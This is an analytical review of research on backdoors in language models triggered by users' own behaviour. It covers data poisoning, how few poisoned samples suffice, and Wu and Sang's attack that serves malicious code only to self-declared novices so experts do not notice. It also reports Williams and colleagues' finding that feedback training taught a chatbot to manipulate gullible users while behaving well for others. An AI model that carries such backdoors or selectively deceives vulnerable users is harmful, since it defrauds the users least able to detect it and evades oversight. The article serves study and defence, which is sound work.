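# Backdoors in AI models that use a user's own behaviour as the trigger

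## Backdoors, triggers and the user as the source of the trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in an AI model and that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. Otherwise the model works about as well as an untouched one. Early backdoors were in image classifiers and were triggered by a small pattern in the picture. Researchers then extended the idea to text, using rare words, inserted sentences or altered characters as triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the later move to subtler triggers, such as a writing style or a type of sentence structure. Some of these triggers are things people do anyway when they talk to a model.

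Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often add a guess ("I think it's Quito, but I'm not sure"), and the model learns to give the right answer regardless. The attacker takes a fraction of the training questions, puts the meaningless phrase "Quartz ledger" in front of them, and changes the answers to agree with the user's guess. After training, the model still answers "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito. If the question starts with the phrase, the model agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement is the payload, meaning whatever the model does once triggered. Nobody types "Quartz ledger" by accident, so the backdoor stays inactive until someone who knows about it uses the phrase.

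Suppose instead that the attacker had altered the examples in which the user writes "I'm not sure". (Khilar did not build this version.) The training and the payload would stay the same, but the trigger would be a phrase that many people write every day, and the backdoor would affect the people least able to notice a wrong answer. This is a behavioural trigger, which users supply unknowingly through ordinary conduct.

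Why does the model learn a condition, instead of just becoming somewhat worse at geography? Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SABER*, write the attacker's version of training as a search for the model parameters that minimise a sum:

average error on clean examples + average error on poisoned examples

A model does badly on the second term if it always corrects the user and on the first if it always agrees. Only the trigger reliably separates the two sets of examples, so the total is lowest for parameters that detect it. The first term also preserves ordinary performance by rewarding correct answers wherever the trigger is absent.

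### Measuring a backdoor

Four numbers describe most of these experiments. In an invented example using the "I'm not sure" backdoor, the attacker alters 200 of the 10,000 training examples, so the poisoning rate is 2%. A tester then asks the model 500 new questions, each once with the trigger and once without.

- The payload appears on 460 of the 500 triggered versions. The attack success rate, or ASR, is 460/500 = 92%.
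- It also appears on 5 of the 500 versions without the trigger. The exposure rate is 5/500 = 1%.
- The model answers 440 of the untriggered versions correctly, which puts its clean performance at 88%. That figure means little alone. If an unpoisoned model gets 445 right (89%), the backdoor has cost one percentage point, and no owner would notice.

Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, proposed the exposure rate for models that write code. Let x be a request, x′ the same request with the trigger added, LLM(·) the model's output and MC the malicious code. The indicator **1**(·) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the test requests:

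ASR = E[ **1**(MC ⊆ LLM(x′)) ]

exposure rate = E[ **1**(MC ⊆ LLM(x)) ]

An exposure rate measured on random requests can miss a backdoor that also responds to inputs similar to its trigger, so careful studies also test near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set it off. Changing a letter in an odd string produces a near miss, but it is not obvious what counts as one for a behavioural trigger. For example, "I'm not certain" is a near miss if the attacker chose a different exact phrase for expressing doubt, but it should set off the backdoor if the attacker wanted to target every user who feels unsure.

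The frequency of the trigger matters as much as the ASR. If a share f of real requests contains the trigger, the payload appears in f × ASR + (1 − f) × exposure rate of all requests. With f at 5%, the invented backdoor's payload appears in 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.6% of requests. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase, f is practically zero and the payload appears only by accident, in about 1% of requests. A behavioural trigger therefore gives the attacker many more victims, but it also gives people many more chances to notice the backdoor.

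Published attack success rates (ASRs) are not always calculated the same way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an ASR of 92.7% for a backdoored agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if the payload appeared in any of them. The rate per single try was 50.9%. They justify their method on the ground that a deployed agent encounters the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but the 92.7% is not comparable with single-try rates from other experiments.

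### Three ways in

The most discussed route is data poisoning, which means planting altered examples in a model's training data. Developers train language models first on a huge amount of web text (pretraining) and then on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets (fine-tuning and the other steps of post-training). Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting altered examples into the pretraining data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of a well-known dataset of 400 million captioned images for about $60. Poisoning the post-training data requires someone closer to the developer, such as the contractor, annotator or dataset supplier that Tan, Huang and Li (2025) consider in *The 'Sure' Trap*.

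Attackers can also train a model themselves and offer it for download. In Jin and colleagues' scenario, the attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public hub such as Hugging Face and has no control over it afterwards. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada, working alone at the security company AISLE, altered five openly available coding models with a small add-on file of extra weights. This took about $30 in computing and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. Each model still repaired bugs correctly, but when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), it also inserted a harmless marker line. The marker appeared on all 613 test requests about the kernel and on none of the 328 others. The account is AISLE's own blog post, and the company sells protection against this threat, so the framing calls for some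 caution, though the experiment itself is simple. About a third of the training examples carried the marker, a share that no one could hope to reach by scattering documents on the web but that anyone who runs the training can easily choose.

The third possibility is compromised training code, for which there is less evidence. Jin and colleagues mention manipulating the training procedure as an alternative to altering the data, though their own attack uses poisoned data and a shared model. An attacker who controls the code can leave the stored dataset clean and interfere during training, so inspecting the data would not reveal the attack. Khilar's experiments suggest how much control over training could help an attacker. Khilar built a detector that analyses a model's weights, then changed the training objective to evade it. The detector recovered none of the triggers, while the backdoor's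 ASR stayed at 100% and clean performance did not change. The experiments used only a handful of small models on a synthetic task.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

The amount of text an attacker would need used to look like the main obstacle to poisoning web data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an implausible amount of writing for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the bigger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250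 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. These documents paired an odd fixed string with gibberish, so that the string would make the trained model produce gibberish.

The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of about 260 billion tokens (word pieces), or 0.00016%. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times larger, but the outcome was almost the same.

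In fine-tuning, the attack success rate also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Tan and colleagues, using a different payload, saw the effect level off above roughly 50 poisoned examples.

People have applied the figure of 250 documents well beyond what the experiment tested. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether it survives realistic post-training. Anthropic's own summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes a backdoor for stealing data more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could install one.

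Hu and colleagues have since tried a harder payload, a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing, and put every model through clean post-training before testing it. With 250 documents, the payload appeared 0.0% of the time in five set-ups covering three model sizes, with one training run per set-up. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, their largest model produced it on 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. The 92.7% result used 0.1% of the training text, which by the same ratio is about 500,000 documents. These results show that 250 documents are not always enough to create a backdoor, but because the harder payload and the post-training were introduced together, we can't tell which of them made 250 documents insufficient.

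An attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for text posted in web comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts reach the training data, so 250 surviving documents would take around 190,000 attempts; Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. They consider that feasible with automated commenting, and it probably is, though it would take a spam campaign. One common processing step, in which a model rewrites the web text, removed gibberish-style poison but let through about two-thirds of planted factual claims. The poison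 in their own training experiments was a preference for one brand over another, with no trigger.

None of these experiments establishes how many poisoned examples a behavioural trigger needs. A phrase that people really use already appears in the clean data with ordinary answers, and each appearance trains the model against the backdoor. Khilar cites theoretical work in which the loss of clean performance that an attacker can't avoid grows with how common the trigger is in clean data. On that argument, "I'm not sure" should be harder to turn into a trigger than "Quartz ledger".

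### Who supplies the trigger, and who is harmed

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors by who triggers them. When attackers trigger the backdoor, the victim is usually the model provider, whose reputation suffers or whose agents do damage. When the trigger is a common word, users set off the backdoor themselves and are its victims, and the payload might be propaganda or false information.

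The division is useful but a little too simple, because an attacker can also harm a user by supplying the trigger, for example by leaving a secret phrase on a web page that the user's agent will later read. A better way to divide these backdoors is by whether the attacker has to do anything once the model is in use. Somebody must get a planted phrase in front of the model each time, whereas a trigger that victims supply requires nothing from the attacker after release.

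Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger. One backdoor responded to a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant, and the other to any file path containing a particular company's name, which would already be present on that company's machines. With 32 tries, the planted string worked on 10.5% of requests and the ordinary path on 92.7%. The two tests differed in more than the trigger, so this gap does not establish that ordinary triggers are stronger, which would go against the theoretical argument above. The rare string was attached to unrelated chores such as searching files, while the company path appeared in requests to set up software, where an agent would naturally download and run something. The trigger-free controls that Hu and colleagues describe cover the chores and a standard set of command-line tasks, but they omit the most useful comparison, which would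 be the same setup requests with another company's name in the path.

When victims supply the trigger themselves, the choice of trigger also determines who is attacked. *BadLingual* (2025) uses the language of the request as the trigger, so the payload reaches only speakers of that language. Its comparison with earlier attacks, which used fixed characters or words, lists all of them as unable to target a particular group. The attacker gives up some control in exchange. Once strangers have downloaded the model, nobody can call off the backdoor, and it can be aimed at one named person only if that person behaves in some way that others do not.

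### Five kinds of behavioural trigger

What users do to set off the backdoor gives a rough sorting.

- They reveal something about themselves. Wu and Sang's trigger is an admission that the user cannot write code. A native language belongs here too, since it identifies the speaker whatever the request is about.
- They write in a certain way. Jin and colleagues use the asterisks that people put around a word for emphasis; grammar mistakes and a recognisable style are other candidates.
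- They ask for a certain thing, or work in a certain setting. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses triggers that depend on meaning instead of rare words, for instance a model that turns negative whenever a particular politician comes up. Mada's Linux kernel condition is of this kind, and so are Hu and colleagues' file paths.
- They carry on a conversation. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) the trigger word sits in the model's own answers during a chat of several turns. The pieces of a trigger can also lie scattered across an exchange, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks.
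- They tap, click or move, and a model that reads the record of those actions finds the trigger in it. No text need be involved.

The categories are not sharply defined, and at least one known trigger fits none of them. *You Are the Trigger* also mentions backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. Users do fine-tune models, but not normally as part of a chat.

More importantly, the sorting describes what the user does, and the model may have learned something narrower. A backdoor meant for people who cannot program may respond only to one fixed sentence and not to other wordings. Hu and colleagues tested for a version of this problem with file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. Before the later rounds of post-training, the ASR was 92.0% on those paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so the model had not memorised particular paths. However, every path contained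 the same company name, and a model that matched only that name would produce the same result. Mada's result is harder to explain by a single matched word. The marker appeared on all 463 requests about kernel files held out from training, and Mada attributes this to the model recognising file locations and coding style.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Wu and Sang call their attack adaptive because its payload varies with the user. Someone who cannot read code receives openly malicious code, someone with moderate skill receives code with a hidden weakness, and an expert receives good code. Jin and colleagues also use the term, but for an attack whose trigger varies with the prompt. The topic of the request determines which emphasised word sets off the backdoor, while the payload is always the same type, a reversed comparison in the model's reasoning.

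An attack could have either property without the other. If the trigger varies, defenders have no fixed string to search for in the training data or in users' requests. If the payload varies, a tester who writes like an expert learns nothing about what a beginner would receive. Khilar uses "adaptive" in a further sense, taken from computer security, where an adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

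## Why an attacker would spare expert users

In Wu and Sang's attack, the backdoored model gives good code to experts who ask for it. A novice will probably run malicious code without ever finding out, but an expert can recognise it, and after one public warning the attacker may lose everyone the model would have reached later.

Malware authors have reasoned this way for years. Security companies open suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. Usually nobody is using that computer, so some malicious programs check for signs of a person, such as mouse movement, clicks or scrolling, and do nothing until they detect them. The file then looks harmless to the analyst but still infects the real victim. As with a behavioural trigger, an ordinary human action activates the attack. However, the malware only has to detect that someone is there, whereas Wu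 and Sang's attack depends on who the person is.

### The attacker's objective

Wu and Sang released their model of this choice as a preprint in 2024 and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. They call it game-theoretic, although only the attacker in it optimises anything. The user has a fixed chance of noticing the attack, and no defender responds. The attacker maximises the expected value of

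A(s) · (κ − D(s, C)) · T(κ)

where s is the code that the model returns, and

- A(s) is the threat that the code poses, from 0 to 1;
- D(s, C) is the probability that a user with skill C notices something wrong;
- κ (kappa) is the risk of exposure that the attacker will tolerate, also from 0 to 1;
- T(κ) is the average time that the malicious model survives at that setting, which is longer when κ is smaller.

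The model has no record of the user's skill, so it has to estimate that skill from the request x. Wu and Sang write the estimate as C = h(x).

An attacker can raise the product in two ways. The first is to hide the malicious part well, for instance as a subtle weakness or a bad link, which lowers D for everybody. But code that has to stay hidden can usually do less damage, so A falls too. The second is to keep the damaging code and choose who receives it.

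Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose κ is 0.1. Openly malicious code has A = 1, and novices, intermediate users and experts notice it with probability 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9. A hidden weakness has A = 0.4, and the three groups notice it with probability 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. T is the same throughout, so it can be left out, and A × (κ − D) comes to:

| Reply | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
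|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious code | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Hidden weakness | 0.036 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Clean code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each group has a different best reply, and together they match the three-way treatment that Wu and Sang propose.

The attacker has to build this policy into the training data. Under Wu and Sang's rule, the attacker adds malicious code to an example only if D, calculated with the guessed skill h(x), is below κ. With the numbers above, the attacker would add openly malicious code only to examples whose requests sound like a novice's.

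### What the attacker gains

Counting replies shows the benefit more directly. Keep the invented probabilities for openly malicious code, and suppose that 60% of users are novices, 30% are intermediate and 10% are experts. If the model attacks everyone, the chance that any one reply exposes it is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.192

If the model attacks every user, someone notices after an average of 1/0.192, or about 5, replies. If it attacks only novices, only the first term remains, so the chance of detection per reply falls to 0.012 and the attack lasts about 83 replies on average. Only 60% of those replies go to novices, so the model gives about 50 malicious replies before someone notices, compared with about 5 when it attacks everyone.

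If the model mistakes 5% of experts for novices, the chance that a reply exposes the attack rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and the average number of replies before exposure falls from 83 to about 61. If it misjudges 13% of experts, they expose the attack about as often as all the novices together.

Mistaking a novice for an expert harms the attacker much less than the reverse, because the attacker loses a victim but raises no alarm. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that experts almost never produce, even if many novices don't produce it either. An outright statement that the user cannot write code, the trigger in Wu and Sang's main experiments, fits well.

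### Weaknesses in the formula

The formula is less sound than the idea behind it. When D exceeds κ, the product is negative. This usefully makes clean code the best response to an expert, but the size of the penalty makes little sense. At the same D, the attacker's penalty for being caught is two and a half times as large for openly malicious code as for the hidden weakness (A = 1 against 0.4), although either discovery exposes the model.

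Averaging creates a bigger problem, because gains from many novices can outweigh the loss from one expert, as if the attack continued after the expert reported it. Survival time T should account for the report ending the attack, but it depends only on the attacker's setting κ, not on who uses the model or what they notice. Counting replies until the first discovery avoids this problem.

Wu and Sang measure neither T nor D, and they say that stealth and survival time still need quantitative measures. The omission is serious because caution helps the attacker only if T falls fast enough as κ rises. Suppose survival is inversely proportional to the tolerated risk, so that T = 1/κ. The product becomes A × (1 − D/κ), which grows as κ grows. The attacker should then tolerate as much risk as possible, which contradicts Wu and Sang's statement that κ should usually be small. If survival falls off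 faster, say T = 1/κ², the best setting is κ = 2D, and caution does help the attacker. Wu and Sang give no data to support either version.

They also maximise over x, the user's request, which the attacker does not write. Read charitably, this means that the attacker searches for the kind of request after which an attack would benefit the attacker most, and makes that the trigger. Wu and Sang describe choosing a trigger in much this way. But the attacker then controls the poisoned dataset, and the formula has no term for it.

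D also covers only what the user notices. Antivirus software may flag the program, or a colleague may review the code, and neither depends on the user's own skill. If such checks expose 5% of attacks, whoever the victim is, then in the worked example a backdoor that attacks only novices lasts about 24 replies instead of 83, while one that attacks everyone lasts about 4 instead of 5. Sparing experts still helps the attacker, but much less. D can also overstate the risk of exposure, because a user who spots odd code may take it for an ordinary mistake, delete it and tell nobody.

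### Can a model tell who is asking?

The strategy also needs h(x) to work, and whether it does depends heavily on what the user has written.

*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) reports the least favourable result for the attacker. Cao and Huang asked two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to place users on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Given only the request, the models were right 16–22% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. But the requests were exam questions, and Cao and Huang assigned the skill levels separately, so the wording held almost no clue to the user's level. After an average of 1.2 follow-up questions, accuracy rose to 56–87%. Language models played some of the users and human volunteers acted out an assigned level for the rest, so real novices may be harder to recognise.

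Estimating a user's skill has a legitimate purpose in an assistant. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025), for example, proposes a programming tool in which one model reads the user's messages for signs such as fluency, organisation and references to past experience, then passes its estimate to another model that adapts the answers. In a product like that, h(x) is an ordinary feature, so its presence would not look suspicious.

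Requests that people write for themselves reveal more about their expertise than exam questions do. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each one. GPT-4.1 then estimated the ratings from the text with an average error of 0.488 points on a five-point scale. Adding data on typing rhythm reduced the error to 0.398. A better baseline than random guessing, which gave an error of 1.6, is to always answer "novice". That would give an error of about 0.95, because the students called themselves novices for 651 of the questions, so using the text roughly halves the error. However, the model also saw ten rated questions from the same student before each estimate, which an attacker who releases a model to strangers would not have.

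Other results suggest that experts are hard to identify. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that expert users wrote longer requests with more jargon than intermediate users did. But a model that scored skill from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert) gave the experts an average of 0.528 and the intermediate users 0.431. The difference is statistically significant but small, so an attacker who relied on such scores would send malicious code to many experts.

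The invented mix of users resembles the mix in real conversations. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to rate the users in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The model rated 63.9% as novices, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts. But the most skilled users appeared mainly in conversations about technical subjects such as programming, which is what people would use an attacker's coding model for.

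Palta and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge, from Copilot's replies alone, how skilled a user each reply seemed to be meant for. The replies assumed too much skill in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.23%. Novice is the lowest level on the scale, so novices can't be underestimated. The 4.23% must all come from the 36.1% of users above that level, which means about 12% of those users were underestimated. The pattern is therefore less convenient for an attacker than the overall rates suggest, even though overestimating users mostly means missing victims.

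### What models pick up without being asked

Models also respond to other user traits. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for these traits inside Llama-2-Chat-13B using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On synthetic conversations, the best probes identified the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. In a study with 19 people, accuracy averaged 78% across age group, gender and education after six turns.

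Chen and colleagues then altered this internal activity to test whether the model's answers would change. The model had originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. A backdoor triggered by user behaviour needs this kind of link between the model's estimate of the user and its answers, and here the link existed without any poisoning.

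The gap between artificial and real users appears elsewhere too. Probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) recovered demographic groups from the introductions in its test conversations with 100% accuracy. With conversations from real participants, the probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) mostly beat chance but reached a macro F1 of only about 0.4. (Macro F1 gives every group equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.)

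High probe scores may also be weak evidence of what a model has inferred. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and calculated how well the input text alone would predict what the probes predicted. In some of them, the text largely explained the result. This weakens the case that models form a detailed picture of their users, but it does little to reduce the risk from backdoors, because a backdoor can respond to surface wording just as well.

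Some models have also given worse answers to people who seem less educated, with no attacker involved. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Results on science questions were less consistent, and GPT-4's small drop was not statistically significant. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography.

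Those models are now old, and few people describe their background before asking a question. Results for subtler cues are less consistent. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) reviews work in which African American English alone elicited negative stereotypes, but also work in which the size and even the direction of the bias depended on how the user's identity was conveyed. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals for any of eight identity groups, but it used only 30 prompts per group, all asking for career advice, which there is little reason to refuse anyone.

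The quality of a user's writing has a more predictable effect on replies. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), replies tend to mirror the prompt's organisation and vocabulary, so less fluent writers get less polished text back. A backdoor aimed at these writers would be harder to spot, since some difference in quality is normal.

### Targeting that nobody designed

The closest evidence for selective attacks comes from an experiment in which no attacker chose the targets. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from users simulated by a language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, training reinforced the top sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the bottom sixteenth.

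In one setting, users brought problems such as gambling or drug use to a therapy chatbot. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. A short profile before each conversation described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model had to tell the two groups apart to get good ratings from both, and a poisoned model learns to recognise its trigger under the same pressure. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that arises without malicious intent.

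Sparing most users also hid the problem from general tests. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This supports Wu and Sang's argument that a narrowly aimed attack is harder to notice, which their formula does not measure.

Williams and colleagues then varied the cue that distinguished gameable users from the others, using equal numbers of each. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people. When there were no profiles and the opening messages differed only slightly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in single-turn conversations but had no trouble over two turns.

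In the hardest version the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify users only from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. These two rates can stand in for h(x) in the worked example. If the model attacks 75% of novices and 20% of everyone else, the chance of exposure per reply is

0.6 × 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.045

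Someone then notices after about 22 replies, roughly 12 of them malicious. This is better for the attacker than the 5 replies from attacking everyone, but far short of the 83 from perfect sorting. The rates are only a rough substitute because they measure gullibility, not programming skill, and come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues also expect them to change with the share of gameable users, because a model that is unsure about someone does best by assuming they are whichever type is more likely.

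## Programming skill as the trigger: the code-generation experiment

In Wu and Sang's experiments, users identify themselves as novices by ending the request with the sentence "I cannot write code." This avoids most of the difficulty of judging skill from a message. The experiments therefore test whether a code model can learn to add malicious code whenever a request contains that sentence, while still solving the user's problem and behaving normally for everyone else.

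Wu and Sang tested five openly available models from 2023 and early 2024: StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, Code Llama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The training data were 17,997 Python examples from a public set of coding instructions. In a chosen share of these examples, they added the trigger sentence to the request and a payload to the answer. The payloads ranged from creating a file or starting useless processes to uploading the user's information and running downloaded malware. They then fine-tuned each model with QLoRA, which saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small number of extra ones.

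The experiment tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and automatic tests check whether the model's version works. The models answered the problems with and without the trigger sentence.

### Counting only the programs that work

The ASR counts every answer that contains the payload, even if the program around it is useless. A user will probably throw a useless program away, and the payload with it. Wu and Sang therefore also report a malicious code survival rate (MCSR):

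MCSR = E<sub>passed</sub>[ **1**(MC ⊆ LLM(x′)) ]

This is the ASR formula, averaged only over the problems for which the answer to the triggered request x′ passes its tests.

With 20% poisoning, for example, DeepSeek-Coder solved 96 of the 164 triggered problems. If all 96 solutions contained the payload, the survival rate would be 100%, even though the other 68 requests produced no working program. Multiplying the survival rate by the pass rate gives the share of requests that produce a working program containing the payload, which here would be 58.5%.

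The survival rate is an imperfect measure of harm, because a program that fails its tests may still carry out the payload when the user runs it. Wu and Sang's written definition requires malicious code that can execute, but their formula only checks that the code is present. The distinction between the two rates matters less for current models, which solve nearly all of HumanEval.

### How much poisoning it took

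At 20% poisoning, or roughly 3,600 examples, the attack success rate reached 100% in most models, and the survival rate also rose. Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder generally learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the StarCoder2 models. No model produced the payload without the trigger sentence (an exposure rate of 0.00%).

The share of problems solved at the first attempt changed as follows:

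| Model | Unpoisoned, plain request | Unpoisoned, with the sentence | 20% poisoned, plain request | 20% poisoned, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 29.88% | 23.17% | 33.54% | 32.93% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 35.98% | 17.68% | 33.54% | 29.27% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 48.17% | 30.49% | 44.51% | 42.68% |
| Code Llama 7B | 37.20% | 4.88% | 34.15% | 35.37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 57.32% | 4.27% | 51.22% | 58.54% |

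Poisoning did little harm to the models' performance on plain requests. DeepSeek-Coder had the largest drop, from 94 solved problems to 84, while StarCoder2-3B solved six more than before. With only 164 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Even without poisoning, adding "I cannot write code." cut the number of problems DeepSeek-Coder solved from 94 to 7, and Code Llama from 61 to 8. Wu and Sang do not explain this. A likely reason is that in HumanEval, a model has to continue a piece of code, and an English sentence at the end leads it to continue the English instead. The poisoned examples then taught the models to write code after that sentence, which would explain why the pass rates recovered.

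If so, the sentence stood out far more in this test than it would in a real chat, where people say all sorts of things about themselves. Pass rates would also mislead anyone looking for the backdoor, because a tester comparing users who say they can't code with users who don't say so would find a huge gap in the clean DeepSeek-Coder. In the poisoned model, the self-declared beginners would get slightly better programs.

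The meaning of the poisoning rates isn't entirely clear. Wu and Sang report zero exposure even at 100%. That would be surprising if every training example had carried both the sentence and the payload, because nothing in the training would have discouraged the payload on plain requests. But they also write of adding poisoned examples to the dataset, so the rate may be relative to the number of clean examples, with "100%" meaning that half of the final mixture is poisoned. The 20% setting would then be about 17%, which changes little.

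### Longer payloads

An attacker who wants to do more damage usually needs more code. Wu and Sang held poisoning at 5%, about 900 examples, and compared payloads of three lengths. The ASRs were:

| Model | 38 characters | 288 characters | 732 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.44% | 12.20% | 7.32% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.39% | 91.46% | 93.29% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 75.00% | 55.49% | 54.88% |
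| Code Llama 7B | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 95.12% | 93.90% | 70.73% |

The researchers' conclusion that the attack weakens notably once the payload exceeds 300 characters mainly describes DeepSeek-Coder. In StarCoder2-3B and StarCoder2-15B, most of the weakening occurs before 288 characters, and in Code Llama the attack doesn't weaken. The longer payloads also did more complicated things, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

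The results give little support to Wu and Sang's suggestion that robustness may grow with model size. They call StarCoder2-15B the most robust of the five models, though they concede that the pattern does not hold between 3B and 7B. At 5% poisoning, the smallest model resisted the attack far better than the largest, and at 1% the 15B model had the highest attack success rate of the three StarCoder2 models. Wu and Sang report no repeated training runs, so some of these changes in ranking may be noise, and five models from three families are too few to establish a rule about size.

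### Several triggers in one model

Wu and Sang propose treating novices, intermediate users and experts differently, which requires a single model to hold several triggers, each with its own payload. They therefore trained StarCoder2-3B, StarCoder2-15B and DeepSeek-Coder on one to five triggers, each at a 20% poisoning rate.

The average attack success rate never fell below 99.39%, exposure stayed at zero, and pass rates did not fall. Wu and Sang attribute most of the 3B model's failures to unstable output, and infer that attacks work better on more capable models. But the reported percentages correspond to about three failed answers in total, too few to support that trend.

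The result shows that one model can hold several backdoors that don't interfere with each other, though the figures are averages over all the triggers, with no breakdown of how often one trigger produced another's payload. None of the reported results test whether a model can give each of the three groups of users its intended kind of code. That would be a harder test because the model would have to respond differently to statements that are close in meaning. In the diagram of the attack, for example, the novice says "I don't know how to program" and the intermediate user says "I'm not familiar with python".

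### Sentences the model had not seen

Real users will not all type the same four words, so a backdoor triggered by one fixed string would miss most of its intended targets.

 

Wu and Sang tested for this by rewriting the trigger as ten sentences with similar meanings. They trained models on two, four, six, eight or ten of these, keeping the total poisoning at 20%, and then tried five other wordings that had not appeared in training. The average ASR on the new wordings was:

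| Sentences in training | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-15B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.66% | 71.10% | 98.90% |
| 4 | 88.90% | 73.78% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 93.05% | 67.68% | 100.00% |
| 8 | 82.80% | 83.05% | 99.51% |
| 10 | 94.02% | 85.85% | 100.00% |

More variety in training helped the two StarCoder2 models, though not steadily, while DeepSeek-Coder needed only two sentences. Exposure on plain requests stayed at zero. This experiment comes the closest of all to a behavioural trigger, because the models were not matching a single string.

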